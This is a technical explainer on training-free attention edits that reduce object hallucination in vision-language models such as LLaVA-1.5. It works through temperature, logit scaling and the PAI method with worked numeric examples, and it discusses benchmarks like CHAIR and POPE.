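# Training-free attention edits against hallucination in vision-language models: attention temperature and the reweighting of visual tokens

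## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how its errors are counted

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. It writes text about a photograph in response to a request, and some of that text describes things that are not in the photograph, which researchers call hallucination. Most often, the model invents an object. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", which an older captioning program wrote for a picture with no bench. Models also get attributes wrong, as in an example from *SAVAA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) where the description mentions a blue and white striped shirt on a child at the beach who is bare-chested in the photograph.

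A training-free attention edit is one way to reduce such errors. It leaves the model's trained weights, the billions of numbers learned from data, unchanged. A few added lines of code instead change the attention weights, which the model computes as it runs and which set how much each earlier piece of the input contributes to the next word. Some edits rescale these weights with a temperature to make them more or less concentrated. Others shift attention from text to image, usually only in chosen layers. The main appeal is that an edit needs no new training data or training run, and a user can switch it off.

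### From image to visual tokens

Much of this research is tested on LLaVA-1.5, an open model simple enough to serve as the example. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from a vision encoder called CLIP-ViT-L-336px, a small two-layer network called the projector, and Vicuna, a chat model with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

The encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 square patches, arranged in 24 rows of 24, each 14 pixels on a side. It outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The projector then converts each vector to the length of the language model's word vectors, which is 5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The language model processes the 576 converted vectors, called visual tokens, in the same way as word vectors.

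The number of visual tokens varies between models. LLaVA-1.5's projector keeps one token per patch, whereas MiniGPT-4 condenses the whole image into 32 tokens (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*). An edit that acts on every visual token therefore changes far more tokens in LLaVA-1.5 than in MiniGPT-4, even with identical settings.

The language model receives everything as one sequence, with the visual tokens ahead of the user's request. From this sequence it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model adds that token to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation until it produces a special token that marks the end. The text grows with every step while the number of visual tokens stays fixed. *Paying More Attention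 to Image* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024) measured a set-up with 576 image tokens and 21 instruction tokens. By the end of a 512-token description, text makes up nearly half of that sequence. Several explanations of hallucination start from this growth in the text's share.

### Attention at one step

The language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between tokens. For every token, each head multiplies the layer's input by trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. Queries and keys determine how strongly two tokens connect, and values carry the information that passes between them.

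To predict the next token, the head compares the query of the latest token with the keys of all $n$ tokens so far:

$$z_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{z_i}},\qquad o=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j v_j$$

Here $q$ is the query of the latest token, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the attention logits $z_j$ into attention weights $a_j$. The head's output $o$ is the average of the values $v_j$, weighted by $a_j$.

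The softmax turns each row of logits into positive weights that sum to one, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. The weights depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them, and a token whose logit is one higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

Adding up the weights on all visual tokens gives the visual share of the row, which Jiang and colleagues call the visual attention ratio. This share is measured for one head in one layer at one step. Any measure of how much a model attends to the image is therefore an average over many such shares, and it can change with the choice of layers and heads.

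An attention sink is a token that draws a lot of attention while carrying little relevant content. The standard example is the token that marks the start of the sequence. Liu and colleagues mapped its weight across the layers of three models and found the effect faint in the shallow layers and clear in the deeper ones. Certain background patches of an image can also act as sinks. When the visual share of attention is low, much of the remainder may therefore go to a sink such as the start token rather than to the words of the prompt or the caption.

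Attention temperature $\tau$ divides each score $z_j$ in the softmax, so $e^{z_j}$ becomes $e^{z_j/\tau}$ in both the numerator and the denominator. The unedited model has $\tau=1$. Lowering $\tau$ below 1 sharpens the attention weights, and raising it above 1 flattens them.

Attention temperature is different from sampling temperature, which most users of chat models know. Sampling temperature divides the final vocabulary scores and controls how random the choice of the next word is. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used a sampling temperature of 0.7 to produce varied answers for human raters to compare. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the top-scoring word, sampling temperature has no effect, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Attention temperature can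 still change the top word, because it alters the information from which the model computes those scores.

### Counting hallucinated objects

The usual measure for captions is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach and colleagues built it on MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Their program splits a caption into words, reduces plurals to singulars and maps synonyms onto the 80 categories, so that "player" counts as a person. It then compares the result with the objects that annotators outlined in the picture and with those that people mentioned in their own captions. (With only one of these two sources, the program flagged objects that were really there.) The output is two ratios:

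$$\text{CHAIR-I}=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR-S}=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The caption with the bench mentions a person, a phone and a bench. One of these three objects is hallucinated, so the caption's CHAIR-I is one third, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated for CHAIR-S. Work on attention edits mostly uses the same protocol. Liu and colleagues took 500 images from the MSCOCO validation set, asked for a detailed description and allowed up to 512 tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the same prompt and token limit.

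CHAIR only looks at what a caption mentions. To bring in what it leaves out, researchers add recall, the share of the real objects that the caption names, as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) does. Object F1 combines recall ($R$) with precision ($P$), the share of mentioned objects that are real, which is simply one minus CHAIR-I:

$$F1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

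Suppose a photograph contains six labelled objects: a person, a dog, a table, a cup, a chair and a bottle. A model writes, "A man and his dog sit at a table with a cup and a laptop." Four of the five objects it names are in the photograph, and the laptop is not. CHAIR-I is therefore 1/5, precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and F1 is 8/11, or about 73%.

| Caption | CHAIR-I | Counts towards CHAIR-S | Recall | F1 |
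|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man and his dog sit at a table with a cup and a laptop. | 20% | yes | 67% | 73% |
| A man and his dog sit at a table with a cup. | 0% | no | 67% | 80% |
| A man sits with his dog. | 0% | no | 33% | 50% |

The second caption is a real improvement. The third removes the laptop by leaving out most of the scene, but it gets the same CHAIR score as the second. Their F1 scores differ, although F1 may also stay level when precision rises and recall falls.

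CHAIR-S can rise with caption length even when the model is unchanged. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the original LLaVA for a short caption and then for a brief description, which mean nearly the same thing. The second request produced captions about 40% longer, and CHAIR-S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Rohrbach and colleagues saw no obvious link between caption length and hallucination when they compared captioning programs in 2018, but those programs wrote sentences of about nine words, so a link would have been hard to detect.

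*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, reports coverage alongside hallucination for this reason. It labels 1,004 images with 337 kinds of object and prompts models with "Describe this image." Its CHAIR score corresponds to CHAIR-I. Cover is the share of labelled objects that the description mentions, and Hal, the hallucination rate, is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object. A fourth score, Cog, counts mentions of objects that annotators had listed in advance as absent but easy to imagine in that scene. The scoring still relies on matching words, which can cause errors, such as counting the verb in "building sandcastles" as an invented building.

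Wang and colleagues also cut finished descriptions to various lengths and scored them. Longer excerpts had both higher coverage and higher hallucination rates. Invented objects appeared mostly in the middle and later parts of a description, so a model that stops early will avoid many of them. Any edit that shortens captions therefore reduces hallucination, even if the model uses the image no better than before.

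The same effect can make a better model look worse. Zhang and colleagues ran two unedited models on AMBER:

| Unedited model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.8% | 63.9% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.7% | 73.6% | 59.2% |

The two models hallucinate about the same fraction of the objects they name, but Qwen3-VL covers more of the scene, and more of its descriptions contain at least one error. Per-caption scores such as Hal and CHAIR-S measure the share of descriptions with at least one error, so they are a poor basis for comparing models that differ in how much they write.

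In POPE, Li and colleagues removed the effect of caption length by replacing the caption with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen differently in each of three versions: at random, from objects common across the whole dataset (the "popular" version), or from objects that tend to appear with those in the picture (the "adversarial" version, generally the hardest). Each version has six questions for each of 500 images, so one dataset yields 9,000 questions across the three versions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports a total of 27,000 for the three datasets in common use.

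POPE is scored by accuracy and by an F1 that counts "yes" as the positive answer. This F1 differs from the object F1 used for captions. A model can score an F1 in the high sixties without being able to tell present objects from absent ones. MultiModal-GPT, an early model, answered "yes" to practically everything on the random version and still scored 66.7%, with an accuracy of 50%. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 reaches an F1 between 84% and 87%, according to its developers. Because each answer is a single word, POPE also reveals little about errors that build up over a long text, and Liu and colleagues expected their edit to matter less there.

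MMHal-Bench falls between the two formats. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 open-ended questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and objects that are not in the image, and GPT-4 grades each answer against a reference. The benchmark covers errors that CHAIR and POPE do not measure, but it has only twelve questions per type, so one or two answers can noticeably change a category score.

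### The remedies that serve as comparisons

Papers on attention edits usually compare them with retraining or with changes to how the model picks its words. For retraining, Sun and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human judgments on which of two answers was more faithful to the image, trained LLaVA on those preferences, and reported a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench. Contrastive decoding leaves the weights unchanged. It runs the model twice at each step, the second time with a degraded or missing image, and subtracts a portion of the second set of scores from the first. This penalises words that are just as likely without the picture, which reflect the language prior, the model's tendency to continue with whatever is probable given the text. The best-known version is VCD, from *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023);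 *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes that the approach reduces object hallucination at all. OPERA, also from 2023, modifies beam search, a procedure that tracks several candidate continuations at once. It penalises candidates in which attention concentrates on a few earlier text tokens, a pattern that often accompanies hallucinated descriptions, and it can go back and choose again. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on LLaVA-1.5. OPERA lowered CHAIR-S from 46.4% to 44.6% under beam search, and VCD lowered it from 58.2% to 51.8% under nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely words. The unedited model's scores in those two settings differ by almost twelve points, more than either method gained, so a comparison between remedies means little unless they use the same decoding procedure.

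## What each edit does to the attention weights

The visual share $M$ and the top patch's fraction of $M$ describe most of what an edit does to a row of attention weights. The second number measures how concentrated attention is within the image. Some edits change only one of these numbers. Others change both, and the direction of the change can depend on a quantity that has no effect on the unedited model.

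An invented row of seven tokens is enough to compare the edits. Three text tokens have attention logits of 3, 1 and 1, and four image patches have logits of 2, 0, 0 and −1. The exponentials sum to 25.52 for the text and 9.76 for the image, so the visual share of attention is 9.76/35.28, or 0.277. The patch with logit 2 has 0.757 of the image's attention and 0.209 of the whole row's. The largest weight, 0.569, goes to the text token with logit 3, which might be a start token acting as an attention sink.

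### The output as a mix of two averages

Kuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Homogeneity of Vision and Text Tokens in Large Vision-and-Language Models*, designed a new attention layer, and on the way they split the standard one into an image part and a text part:

$$o=M\,\bar v_{\text{image}}+(1-M)\,\bar v_{\text{text}}$$

The first average runs over the value vectors of the visual tokens, each counted by its portion of the visual share. The second does the same for all the other tokens, including the start token. The split is exact and holds for every head of an unedited model. The visual share itself depends on two sums:

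$$M=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_V-S_T)}},\qquad S_V=\ln\sum_{j\in V}e^{z_j},\qquad S_T=\ln\sum_{k\in T}e^{z_k}$$

$V$ is the set of visual tokens and $T$ is the set of all other tokens. The difference $S_V - S_T$ equals $\log(M/(1-M))$, the log-odds of the visual share $M$. In the invented row, it is $2.28 - 3.24 = -0.96$.

An edit can therefore change how much each average contributes to the mix and which patches dominate the image average, but it cannot add visual information. If the vision encoder failed to register a small bench in the background, no value vector contains information about the bench, and changing the weights cannot recover it. An edit can only help with errors where the value vectors hold the right information and the model gives it too little weight.

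In deeper layers, the text average also contains visual information, because the text tokens have already attended to the image patches in earlier layers. The image can therefore have a strong influence even when its share of the attention in a deep layer is low. Moving weight from text to image in such a layer may replace processed visual information with raw visual information.

The calculation for a single row of attention weights is exact only in the first edited layer. Editing that layer changes its output, which alters the queries, keys and values of the next layer. An edit to many layers therefore acts on rows that its effects in earlier layers have already changed indirectly.

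### Adding a constant to the visual logits

The simplest edit adds the same number $b$ to the logit of every visual token. This multiplies each visual exponential by $e^b$ and leaves the text exponentials as they were. The new visual share is

$$M'=\frac{M e^{b}}{M e^{b}+1-M}$$

The log-odds of the visual share rise by exactly $b$. The attention weights of all patches grow by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. The head's output therefore moves along the straight line from the text average towards the image average.

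Setting $b=\ln 2$, about 0.69, doubles the odds of the visual share. In the invented row the share rises from 0.277 to 0.433, less than double because the weights must still sum to one, and the top patch still holds 0.757 of the visual share. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* that image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 made up around 90% of the input but received only about 10% of the attention. Doubling the odds would raise a 10% share to 18%. The formula also gives the $b$ needed to reach a target share, and raising 10% to one half would take $b=\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

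The other tokens lose the attention that the image gains, each in proportion to the weight it had. In the invented row, each text token loses 22% of its weight. The token with logit 3 had by far the most weight, so it supplies 79% of the attention that moves to the image. If that token is a sink, the edit takes fairly little from the words of the prompt or the caption, even though the total text share falls considerably. The edit may then weaken the language prior less than the drop in text share suggests.

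*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B, a text model, the value vectors of sink tokens add nearly the same vector to the output at every position, acting like a fixed bias. Taking weight from a sink therefore reduces a bias that later layers may rely on, in addition to any effect on the balance between image and text.

A method can also add a separate constant to each patch's logit. *SAGE* (2026) raises the logits of patches in a region relevant to the question and lowers those of the others. If the top patch in the invented row gets $+\ln 2$ and the other three get $-\ln 2$, the visual share rises to 0.385 and the top patch's portion of that share rises to 0.926. Both increases can be calculated from the original weights and the chosen constants.

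### Changing the temperature of the whole row

An attention temperature $\tau$ divides every logit in the row. For any two tokens $j$ and $k$, the ratio of their weights changes to

$$\frac{a'_j}{a'_k}=\left(\frac{a_j}{a_k}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

The top patch starts with 7.4 times the weight of a patch with logit 0. At $\tau=2/3$, which is the same as multiplying all logits by 1.5, the ratio becomes 20. At $\tau=2$ it is 2.7. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so sharpening helps only if the model already ranks the right patches highly.

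Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a row is. It is defined as $H=-\sum_j a_j\ln a_j$, which is zero when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ tokens have equal weight. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that lowering the temperature always lowers the entropy, except in the trivial case where all logits are equal. With $\beta=1/\tau$, the rate of change is

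$$\frac{dH}{d\beta}=-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where the variance of the logits counts each token by its current weight. A variance cannot be negative, so the entropy can only fall as $\beta$ grows. The formula also shows where a temperature has little effect. If one token already holds nearly all the weight, or if the logits are nearly equal, the variance is close to zero and the entropy barely moves. In the invented row the entropy is 1.29, out of a maximum of 1.95. It falls to 0.85 at $\tau=2/3$ and rises to 1.75 at $\tau=2$.

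A given temperature has a larger effect in long rows. Veličković and colleagues found that the gap between the highest and lowest logits in Gemma 2B, a small text model, averages 5.7 across heads. Suppose a row has 600 tokens, about the length of LLaVA-1.5's input, and one token's logit is 5.7 above the others, which are all equal. That token gets 33% of the weight at $\tau=1$, 90% at $\tau=2/3$, and only 3% at $\tau=2$.

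Applying a temperature to the whole row can raise or lower the visual share. At $\tau=2/3$ the share in the invented row falls to 0.184, because the highest logit belongs to a text token and sharpening favours it. At $\tau=2$ the share rises to 0.406. As $\tau$ grows, all tokens approach equal weight, so the visual share approaches the fraction of tokens that are visual, which is four sevenths in the invented row and around 90% in the inputs that Chen and colleagues used. Strong flattening in a model like LLaVA-1.5 therefore sends a lot of attention to the image, most of it spread thinly over hundreds of patches. If such an edit reduces hallucination, the lower concentration, the higher visual share, or both could explain it.

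A low entropy for the whole row is equally ambiguous, because attention may be concentrated on one relevant patch or nearly all on the start token. Telling these cases apart requires computing the entropy over the visual tokens alone, after dividing their weights by $M$.

### Scaling only the visual logits

Some edits multiply the visual logits by a factor $m$ and leave the text logits alone. Chen and colleagues do this in AdaptVis, a method for questions about where objects are, and Zhang and colleagues do it in SAVAA with a factor that varies from word to word. The new visual share is

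$$M'=\frac{\sum_{j\in V}e^{m z_j}}{\sum_{j\in V}e^{m z_j}+\sum_{k\in T}e^{z_k}}$$

Within the image, this edit is a change of temperature, with $\tau=1/m$. Chen and colleagues describe it as changing the temperature of the image attention, but they call the multiplier $m$ itself the temperature, which reverses the usual meaning. In their results, a "temperature above one" therefore sharpens attention, and a temperature below one flattens it.

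Unlike a temperature on the whole row, this edit also changes the image's position relative to the text. Multiplying the visual logits of the invented row by 1.5 turns them into 3, 0, 0 and −1.5. The top patch's portion rises from 0.757 to 0.900, and the visual share rises from 0.277 to 0.466. A small calculation shows when the share goes up:

$$\frac{d}{dm}\ln\frac{M'}{1-M'}=\sum_{j\in V}p_j z_j$$

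Here $p_j$ is patch $j$'s portion of the visual share at the current value of $m$. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the visual logits. A slightly larger $m$ raises the visual share if this average is positive and lowers it if the average is negative. In the invented row, the average starts at 1.48, so the share rises. If all the visual logits were below zero, any $m$ above one would reduce the share.

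Zhang and colleagues also divide the logits of the input text by a fixed factor, up to 1.7 in their settings. This lowers positive logits but raises negative ones. For example, dividing a logit of −5 by 1.7 raises it to −2.9, which increases that token's exponential almost eightfold. Zhang and colleagues write that amplifying the visual logits increases the attention mass on visual evidence and that suppressing the text logits reduces the influence of language priors. Both statements hold if the logits that carry most of the attention weight are positive, but can fail otherwise.

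### The absolute-value rule

Liu and colleagues use a different formula in PAI, their method for giving the image more attention. For each visual token it computes

$$z'_j=z_j+\alpha\,|z_j|$$

A positive visual logit $z_j$ becomes $(1+\alpha)z_j$ and a negative one becomes $(1-\alpha)z_j$, so both increase when $\alpha$ is above zero. The text logits don't change, so the visual tokens' share of attention always rises unless every visual logit is exactly zero. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for LLaVA, 0.6 for Shikra, which also has many visual tokens, and 0.2 for models that condense the image into a few tokens.

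In the invented row, the rule with $\alpha=0.5$ changes the visual logits to 3, 0, 0 and −0.5. The visual share becomes 0.471, and the top patch's portion of that share becomes 0.885, close to the result of multiplying by 1.5. The two rules differ only in how they treat the one patch with a negative logit.

The rule preserves the order of the patches as long as $\alpha$ is below one. At exactly one, all negative logits become zero, so even patches that the model had ranked far apart are tied. Above one, the order of these patches reverses, and the one with the most negative original logit ranks highest among them. The published settings fall outside that range.

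### An offset that the softmax ignores

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that attention weights depend only on the differences between logits. An offset shared by all the logits therefore has no effect on the unedited model, but it does affect any edit that scales only some of them.

Subtracting 3 from every logit of the invented row changes the text logits to 0, −2 and −2 and the visual logits to −1, −3, −3 and −4, but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Multiplying these visual logits by 1.5 gives −1.5, −4.5, −4.5 and −6, which lowers the visual share from 0.277 to 0.163. In the original row, the same multiplication raised it to 0.466.

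| Edit | Offset of the row | Visual share | Top patch's portion of the visual share | Top patch's weight in the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | either | 0.277 | 0.757 | 0.209 |
| Add ln 2 to visual logits | either | 0.433 | 0.757 | 0.328 |
| Whole row, τ = 2/3 | either | 0.184 | 0.900 | 0.166 |
| Whole row, τ = 2 | either | 0.406 | 0.510 | 0.207 |
| Visual logits × 1.5 | original | 0.466 | 0.900 | 0.420 |
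| Visual logits × 1.5 | lowered by 3 | 0.163 | 0.900 | 0.147 |
| Absolute-value rule, α = 0.5 | original | 0.471 | 0.885 | 0.417 |
| Absolute-value rule, α = 0.5 | lowered by 3 | 0.483 | 0.510 | 0.247 |

If every logit is lowered by $c$ before scaling, a scaled visual logit is $m(z_j-c)$ and an unscaled text logit is $z_k-c$. Relative to the text logits, each visual logit is then $(m-1)c$ lower than if the original row had been scaled. With $m=1.5$ and $c=3$, it is 1.5 lower, which divides the odds of the visual share by about 4.5. The top patch's portion is 0.900 in both cases, because shifting all visual logits by the same amount does not change the proportions within the image.

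The absolute-value rule avoids the drop in visual share, but its effect within the image depends on the offset. In the lowered row, all four visual logits are negative, so $\alpha=0.5$ halves them. This is equivalent to applying a temperature of 2 within the image and raising the whole image relative to the text. The top patch's logit rises by 0.5 and the weakest patch's by 2. The visual share reaches 0.483, but the top patch's weight in the whole row increases only from 0.209 to 0.247. Most of the extra attention goes to patches whose logits were low before the edit.

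This conflicts with the rationale that Liu and colleagues give for the rule. They want to strengthen attention in its original direction, and they argue that heads with lower attention values to the image receive less intervention. That is true for positive logits, but lower negative logits receive more intervention because their absolute values are larger. With $\alpha=0.5$, a visual share of 10% rises to 15% if all the visual logits in a row equal −1, and to 58% if they all equal −5.

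These examples use invented numbers and don't show where the logits of real models lie. Training does not directly constrain the offset shared by all logits in a row, because the softmax removes it before it can affect the model's predictions. For instance, adding one fixed vector $u$ to every key adds $q\cdot u$ to every logit in the row and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Two models with identical behaviour could therefore respond differently to the same multiplication.

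Some measurements suggest that negative visual logits are common. *Massive Activations* averaged the attention logits over all heads in each layer of LLaMA2-7B. In the deeper layers, many of them were negative, while those of the sink tokens were slightly positive. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) computes the mean visual logit of a layer, over all heads and patches, and intervenes if it is below −5. On 500 POPE questions, the mean for LLaVA-1.5-7B was below −5 in an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers monitored.

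The measurements make it unsafe to assume that multiplying visual logits raises attention to the image, but a mean of −5 does not determine whether the visual share would rise or fall in any one head. That depends on the attention-weighted average, which the highest logits dominate, and a head may have a handful of patches well above zero among hundreds far below. It is safer to record the visual share before and after the edit, in the layers and heads where it applies.

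The problem also affects methods that read the logits without changing them. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) averages the absolute values of the visual logits over heads, so that positive and negative values do not cancel, and uses the result as a map of where the heads agree. For a single head with the logits in the invented row, the absolute values are 2, 0, 0 and 1, and the patch with the largest logit ranks first. In the lowered row they are 1, 3, 3 and 4, and the same patch ranks last. A fixed threshold such as Jana and colleagues' −5 has a similar weakness, and they used −6 for their other model, Qwen-VL-Chat.

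The correction also works through the layer's input, from which the model computes the query. The same query multiplies the keys of both visual and text tokens, so a step that raises the mean visual logit may raise the text logits too. Any increase shared equally by all the logits leaves the attention weights unchanged.

An edit can avoid the dependence on the offset by multiplying the visual logits by $m$ and then adding the constant that restores the original visual share. With $m=1.5$, that constant is −0.83 in the invented row and +0.67 in the lowered row. Both rows then have a visual share of 0.277, and the top patch holds 0.900 of it, so the edit changes only the sharpness of attention within the image. Adding a constant without scaling changes only the visual share. An experiment that ran these two edits separately could show whether a gain comes from the change in sharpness or the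 change in visual share. Multiplying the visual logits without adding the constant cannot show this, because it changes both.

### Before or after the softmax

The edits so far change the logits before the softmax, but an edit can also change the weights afterwards. If it multiplies each visual weight by $c$, the row sums to $1+(c-1)M$, which is 1.277 for $c=2$ in the invented row. Dividing every weight by that sum restores the total to one and gives the same row as adding $\ln c$ to the visual logits. Chen and colleagues use this equivalence when they test whether more attention to the image helps. They add constants to the logits and label the results by the corresponding factor on the weights, from 1.2 to 2.

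Without the division, the image's contribution doubles while the text's stays the same, so the head's output is no longer an average of value vectors. When the weights in each row sum to one, any component shared by all the value vectors passes through the head unchanged. *SageAttention2* (2024), a method for computing attention faster with low-precision numbers, relies on this property when it subtracts the mean value vector before the computation and adds it back at the end. The shared component can be large. In CogVideoX, a video model, some entries of the value vectors lie between 8 and 9 for every token. With weights that sum to 1.277, a shared entry of 8.5 would come out as 10.9, even if every image patch were blank. An edit after the softmax should therefore renormalise the row. Otherwise, its effect combines a shift towards the image with an increase in the size of the head's output.

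In practice, adding a constant before the softmax is easier. Models already add a mask to the logits, set to minus infinity for later tokens so that no token can attend to those after it. The constant can go into the same mask, and the softmax then renormalises the weights.

A temperature on the whole row can also be applied after the softmax, by raising each weight to the power $1/\tau$ and dividing by the new sum. Multiplying only the visual logits has no such equivalent, and neither does the absolute-value rule. Both edits depend on the offset shared by all the logits in the row, which the softmax removes, so their effects can't be calculated from the attention weights alone.

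## The view that the model looks at the image too little

The simplest reason to raise the image's share of attention is that it is low. Chen and colleagues measured that share in LLaVA-1.5 on WhatsUp, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about where one object is in relation to another. They took the first token of each answer, summed its attention weights on the image, and averaged the sums over all heads and questions. The image had about 90% of the tokens but received about 10% of the attention. The questions are short, with 30 to 40 text tokens against 576 visual ones. At 35 text tokens, an average text token gets around 150 times the weight of an average visual token.

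As a description gets longer, the model has more text to attend to besides the image. Liu and colleagues tracked LLaVA's attention shares as it wrote descriptions and compared the process to autocompletion, in which the model continues its own text instead of attending to the image throughout. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, call this tendency attention drift. It would help explain why invented objects appear mostly in the middle and later parts of a description.

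Much of the attention that the image does not get goes to the start token. This token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its representation carries no information about the input, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Unlike words that come after the image, it cannot pass on information absorbed from the image. Moving weight from the start token to the image is therefore about the best change an attention edit could make, because it replaces a constant with information about the input.

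Some evidence also suggests that the vision encoder captures the information needed to avoid a hallucination. *NoLan* (2026) tested LLaVA's vision encoder, CLIP, on cases in which LLaVA had hallucinated an object, by comparing CLIP's representation of the image with its representation of the object's name. The comparison indicated whether the object was present. However, some of this information may be lost before it reaches the language model, which receives separate patch vectors that have passed through a projector, whereas CLIP compares a whole image with a text. *NoLan* also describes a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, for which LLaVA-1.5-13B gives the number as seven whether or not it receives the image.

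Chen and colleagues averaged over correct and incorrect answers alike, so the 10% figure describes how the model normally works. It would point to low attention as a cause of hallucination only if the share were lower when the model answers incorrectly. The average also hides differences between layers. Attention to the image is highest in the earliest layers and has a modest second peak in the middle ones. Chen and colleagues argue that where the model attends within the image matters more than how much it attends to the image overall.

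### Hallucinations that survive without the image

Liu and colleagues offer more direct evidence from an effect they call text inertia, in which a model produces the same hallucination even without the image. They had three models, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, describe photographs, and used CHAIR to find the hallucinated objects. For each object, they cut the description just before its name, removed the image, and let the model continue from the request and the remaining text. GPT-4 then checked whether the first ten new tokens named the same object, allowing for synonyms. According to Liu and colleagues, a substantial share of the hallucinations recurred.

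The test shows that the text alone was enough to produce those objects, but the model may still have used the image when it had one, since the image and the text may both have favoured the same wrong word. The test also lacks a control, because it covers only hallucinated objects. After "a man sits at a table with a", a model may well continue with "cup" whether or not the photograph contains one.

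*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) defines a measure that could serve as that control. It scores each token by how much its probability falls when noise covers the image, and calls a token image-invariant if the score is within 0.25 of zero. The score can be computed for both real and hallucinated objects. If tokens for real objects were image-invariant as often as tokens for hallucinated ones, independence from the image could not by itself explain the hallucinations.

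*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) offers a rival explanation, attributing most hallucinated objects to visual bias, meaning that something in the image prompts the wrong word. In one of its tests, blanking out the five visual tokens that drew the most attention for a false object removed 74% of such objects. A hallucination could pass both tests, since the text may be sufficient to produce a bench while a bench-like patch in the image also contributes to it.

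Newer models have a related problem. The AI news site The Decoder reported on a study in which researchers asked models questions about images they had not supplied. Models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases. The rate rose to 90–100% when the researchers added instructions of the kind common in evaluations. These results show a strong language prior, but they are not evidence for attention edits, because the input contained no visual tokens to reweight.

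### How PAI works

PAI, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, intervenes both in the attention layers and in the final scores.

Each time the model predicts a token, every head computes a row of attention weights for the latest token in the sequence. PAI edits only that row, so the rows for the image patches and nearly all of the request stay as the model computed them before it began to write. The effects can still accumulate over a long description, because later tokens attend to words that the model processed under the edit.

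PAI applies the absolute-value rule to the row's visual logits in all heads, whereas earlier work on text models had selected particular heads.

PAI selects the layers it edits, beginning at the depth where the sink pattern has emerged. It detects this depth from the similarity of hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. The sink is faint in the shallow layers, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model is still encoding the meaning of the input there. Once this encoding settles, the sink appears, and they interpret the attention it collects as surplus that could go to the image. In their released code, however, the user enters the first and last layers by hand. The example commands use 2 and 32.

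After the last layer, PAI compares the scores with those from a second run that has the request and the text so far but no image:

$$s=\gamma\,s_{\text{with image}}-(\gamma-1)\,s_{\text{text only}}$$

This is a form of contrastive decoding. With $\gamma=1.1$, the published setting, each word's score moves by a tenth of the difference between the two runs, so the correction can only reverse close decisions. Suppose "bench" scores 10 with and without the image, while "tree" scores 9.8 with it and 7 without. "Bench" stays at 10, and "tree" rises to 10.08 and moves ahead.

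### What PAI achieved in 2024

In Liu and colleagues' own tests with greedy decoding, PAI reduced both CHAIR scores on every model:

| Model | CHAIR-S, unedited | CHAIR-S, PAI | CHAIR-I, unedited | CHAIR-I, PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.6% | 24.8% | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.8% | 26.3% | 11.1% | 8.8% |
| Shikra | 51.2% | 37.6% | 14.4% | 10.0% |

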